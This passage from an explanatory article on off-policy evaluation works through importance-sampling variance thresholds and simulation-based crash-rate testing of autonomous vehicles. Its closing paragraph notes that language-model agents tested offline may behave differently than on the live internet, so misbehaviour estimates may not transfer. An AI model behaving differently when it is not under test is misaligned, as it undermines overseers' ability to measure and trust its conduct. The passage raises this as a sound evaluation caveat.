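$$\frac{p}{N}\left(\frac{\pi^2\mu}{b}-\pi^2\mu^2\right)$$

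to the variance. The target's probability cancels when we compare the two, and keeping the action gives the lower error if

$$b>\frac{1}{\mu\,(Np+1)}$$

For example, if users play a song 5% of the times it is recommended and 1,000 of the decisions occur in that context, the threshold is 2%. At that rate, the evaluator can expect 20 recommendations of the song and one play. Roughly, an action is worth sampling if the evaluator can expect at least one success from it.

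Below the threshold, dropping the action may or may not help. The calculation also holds the other actions' probabilities fixed. In practice, any probability given to the new action is taken from the others, which increases their variance, so adding even an action above the threshold can make the estimate worse.

In their main theory, Douglas and colleagues still exclude designs that drop some of the target policy's actions. These designs collect no information about the dropped actions, and which actions are best to keep depends on the sample size and other factors the designer may not control.

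Their simulations suggest that the exclusion adds little error. The target chose equally among 200 of the most promising of 100,000 items. One kind of sampling policy chose equally among only the *k* items with the highest estimated rewards. With 1,000 decisions, the best choice was *k* = 181, which gave a mean squared error of 0.000039, compared with 0.000050 for a policy that sampled every item in proportion to a power of its estimated reward. With 100,000 decisions, the two errors were practically equal. Neither policy had a lower error than the best design in the main theory, which keeps all of the target's actions.

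The items that the sampling policy excluded had low estimated rewards on a scale starting at zero, so leaving them out caused little bias. But a hard limit often removes actions with large losses, and the bias can then be as large as the value the evaluator wants to estimate.

### Moving the danger into a simulator

In a simulator, the evaluator can take dangerous actions as often as accuracy requires because they do no real damage. In the two-action example, the evaluator gets the most accurate estimate by taking the dangerous action half the time, which would be disastrous in the real world.

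*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to self-driving cars. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that measuring a car's crash rate takes an enormous number of miles. The test environment surrounds the car with simulated vehicles trained to create dangerous situations more often than real drivers do. Importance weights correct for the extra danger, so the estimated crash rate stays unbiased. The method made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

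Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 2% of those cases. Its crash rate is 2 per million encounters, and observing 100 crashes would take about 50 million encounters. If simulated drivers cut in once in every ten encounters, about 50,000 encounters would produce 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the expected estimate is still 2 per million.

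Training the simulated drivers is difficult because almost all traffic is uneventful. According to Mcity, a vehicle-testing center at the University of Michigan, the team removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that require action, such as when a driver runs a red light.

The estimate is unbiased with respect to the simulated world. If real drivers cut in once in 5,000 encounters instead of the simulated once in 10,000, the car's real crash rate is 4 per million, but the simulation will still return 2 per million however long it runs. The designers therefore need good data on ordinary traffic. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) describes sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the speed and direction of cars and pedestrians. Such data is easier to get than data on forbidden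 actions, because people can observe other drivers without causing a crash.

A closed-track test can replace the simulated car with a real one. Feng and colleagues also drove an automated car on highway and urban test tracks, where augmented reality supplied the surrounding traffic. The car's braking and steering were real, but the result still depended on the model of other drivers.

Developers who test language models as agents face a similar choice. Cutting a model off from the live internet during a test protects outside websites, but the model may act differently when it can't reach a live site or is given a copy instead. An estimate of how often it misbehaves could then be unbiased for the closed environment but wrong for the open internet.
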